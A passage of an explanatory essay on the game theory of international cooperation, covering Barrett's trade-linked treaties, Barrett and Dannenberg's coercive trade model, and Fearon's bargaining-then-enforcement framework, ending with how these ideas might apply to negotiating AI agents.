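Treaty designers can also create the incentive by linking a public good to trade. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer banned trade in certain chemicals between members and non-members, so joining became more attractive as other countries joined. According to Barrett's *The Paris Agreement* (2016), the Montreal Protocol reduced greenhouse gases by four to five times as much as the Kyoto Protocol tried and failed to. He thinks the international system is very bad at enforcement and very good at coordination, so negotiators should look for treaties that need only coordination. Barrett (2022) adds that research spending may be worthwhile because it could help make such treaties possible, as well as because it lowers costs.

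The switch is less dependable than this sounds. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, modelled a group of countries that contribute to a public good and impose tariffs on countries outside the group. If outsiders cannot retaliate, the result depends on how a country's gain from free-riding compares with its gain from imposing tariffs as the only member, and with its gain from joining everyone else and so escaping their tariffs.

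| How the gain from free-riding compares | Resulting game |
|---|---|
| Larger than both trade gains | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| Smaller than the gain from imposing tariffs, larger than the gain from escaping them | Chicken |
| Larger than the gain from imposing tariffs, smaller than the gain from escaping them | Coordination game with a good and a bad equilibrium |
| Smaller than both trade gains | Joining is always best |

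If outsiders can retaliate, only a Prisoner's Dilemma or a coordination game is possible. Even in the coordination game, the worse equilibrium is risk-dominant, so cautious countries may still choose it.

Barrett and Dannenberg then let groups of people vote on whether to link the two issues. Groups tried linkage more often when a single vote was enough, but they coordinated more successfully and did better overall when linkage needed a majority large enough to make joining worthwhile for everyone else.

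Players who solve the coordination problem may still disagree about how to divide the contributions. In the game with six players, three could contribute 15 each and the other three 25. This is also an equilibrium, because every contribution is needed to reach the target. The players would all prefer this to losing everything, but they would disagree about who should contribute 25. Barrett mostly avoids this question by looking at equilibria in which everyone contributes the same amount.

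### Why a sequence still needs separate remedies

Fearon's argument shows that one case can involve several causes, but this doesn't make them a single cause. In his formulas, the detection lag Δ and the temptation a appear in the condition for keeping a deal, but not in the expected delay. Once both deals are enforceable, even instant detection of cheating would therefore not shorten the standoff.

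Bringing the two deals closer together shortens the delay. If the choice were between 0.6 and 0.4 instead of 0.7 and 0.3, the expected delay at a discount rate of 0.1 would fall from 4 periods to about 1.7, and the share of the gains lost would fall from 29 to 14 percent. A mediator that finds a compromise is therefore useful in the first phase, and an inspector is useful in the second.

Raising the cost of disagreement affects both phases but is a poor substitute for solving the problem in either. If both costs rose from 0.2 to 0.6, the deals would be easier to enforce and the delay would fall to about 2.2 periods. But the states would lose more in each period of waiting, and in the equilibrium without immediate concessions, this would exactly offset the gain from the shorter delay. Each state would still expect only 0.3 per period, the same as it would get by conceding at the start.

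Fearon himself lists bargaining as an obstacle distinct from cheating. He also distinguishes it from what political scientists call the relative-gains problem, in which a state refuses a good deal because its partner might use its larger share to extract more later. He regards the relative-gains problem as a commitment problem that may arise only if there is also a bargaining problem, since the states could otherwise divide the gains so that neither grew stronger than the other. This explanation depends on treating bargaining and commitment as separate problems.

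Coordination failure fits the two phases less neatly than the other causes do. If the two deals are identical, the formula gives an expected delay of zero, but agents can still choose different options when both are equally good, as in version A. Fearon's states avoid this because each can see when the other concedes, so both know which deal they have chosen. He also assumes that both will punish cheating in the same way, although constant defection is another equilibrium of the second phase. Agents could agree on terms and still fail because neither expects the other to keep them. Coordination failure is therefore better described as a risk in both phases than as a stage, since agents have to form matching expectations in each.

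Treating the causes as stages helps an analyst decide what to look for next. If a remedy fixes one problem and the agents still fail, the analyst should check whether the remedy has exposed another problem before concluding that the diagnosis was wrong.

### How far a theory of states applies to AI agents

Fearon limited his states to two deals because governments find it hard to produce new offers. A minister may have to win over several departments before proposing a compromise, whereas an AI agent can produce a hundred proposals in a minute. In standard models where bargainers can offer any division and know each other's payoffs, they agree immediately however patient they are. This is a reason to expect AI agents to hold out less than states do.

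Faster communication may not bring faster agreement if agents are unsure how stubborn their partners are. Fearon cites a result by Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul that when bargainers are uncertain of each other's strategies rather than valuations, almost any bargaining procedure leads to a contest of holding out as the time between offers shrinks. This could easily describe agents whose principals may have secretly bound them to a demand. In Fearon's own model, the delay depends on how much the parties value the future, not on how quickly they can exchange messages. Two agents that reply within a second could therefore hold out for weeks if their principals lost little by waiting.

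Automation could help more with the second phase, enforcement. If a shared log revealed every violation at once, Δ would be close to zero and cheating would bring almost no gain. Two firms with a contract can also go to court, whereas states have no government above them to enforce their agreements. Many deals between AI agents, such as a single purchase through a trusted payment service, may have no enforcement phase worth modelling. But some violations leave no clear record, and an operator may replace an agent or give it a new identity before anyone can retaliate.

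The selection effect probably carries over, though not to most of the experiments described so far. Researchers usually assign agents to a game, so an agent that expects its partner to cheat still has to play. Outside the laboratory, it could decline to deal at all. A company that examined only its agents' failed negotiations would miss the deals they never tried to negotiate, and might spend too much on bargaining skill and too little on enforcement.

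Liang and Xu's agents nearly always agreed but took more than twice as many rounds as theory predicted, so language models can waste time in bargaining. The experiment does not test Fearon's explanation, because the buyer had private information and the agents could propose many different contracts. In a direct test, two agents would choose between two unequal deals, then play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma under the deal they chose. Researchers could separately vary the chance of another round and how quickly agents detect defection. If Fearon's model applies, a higher chance of another round should make agents hold out longer, while faster detection should affect bargaining only by changing which deals they can enforce.
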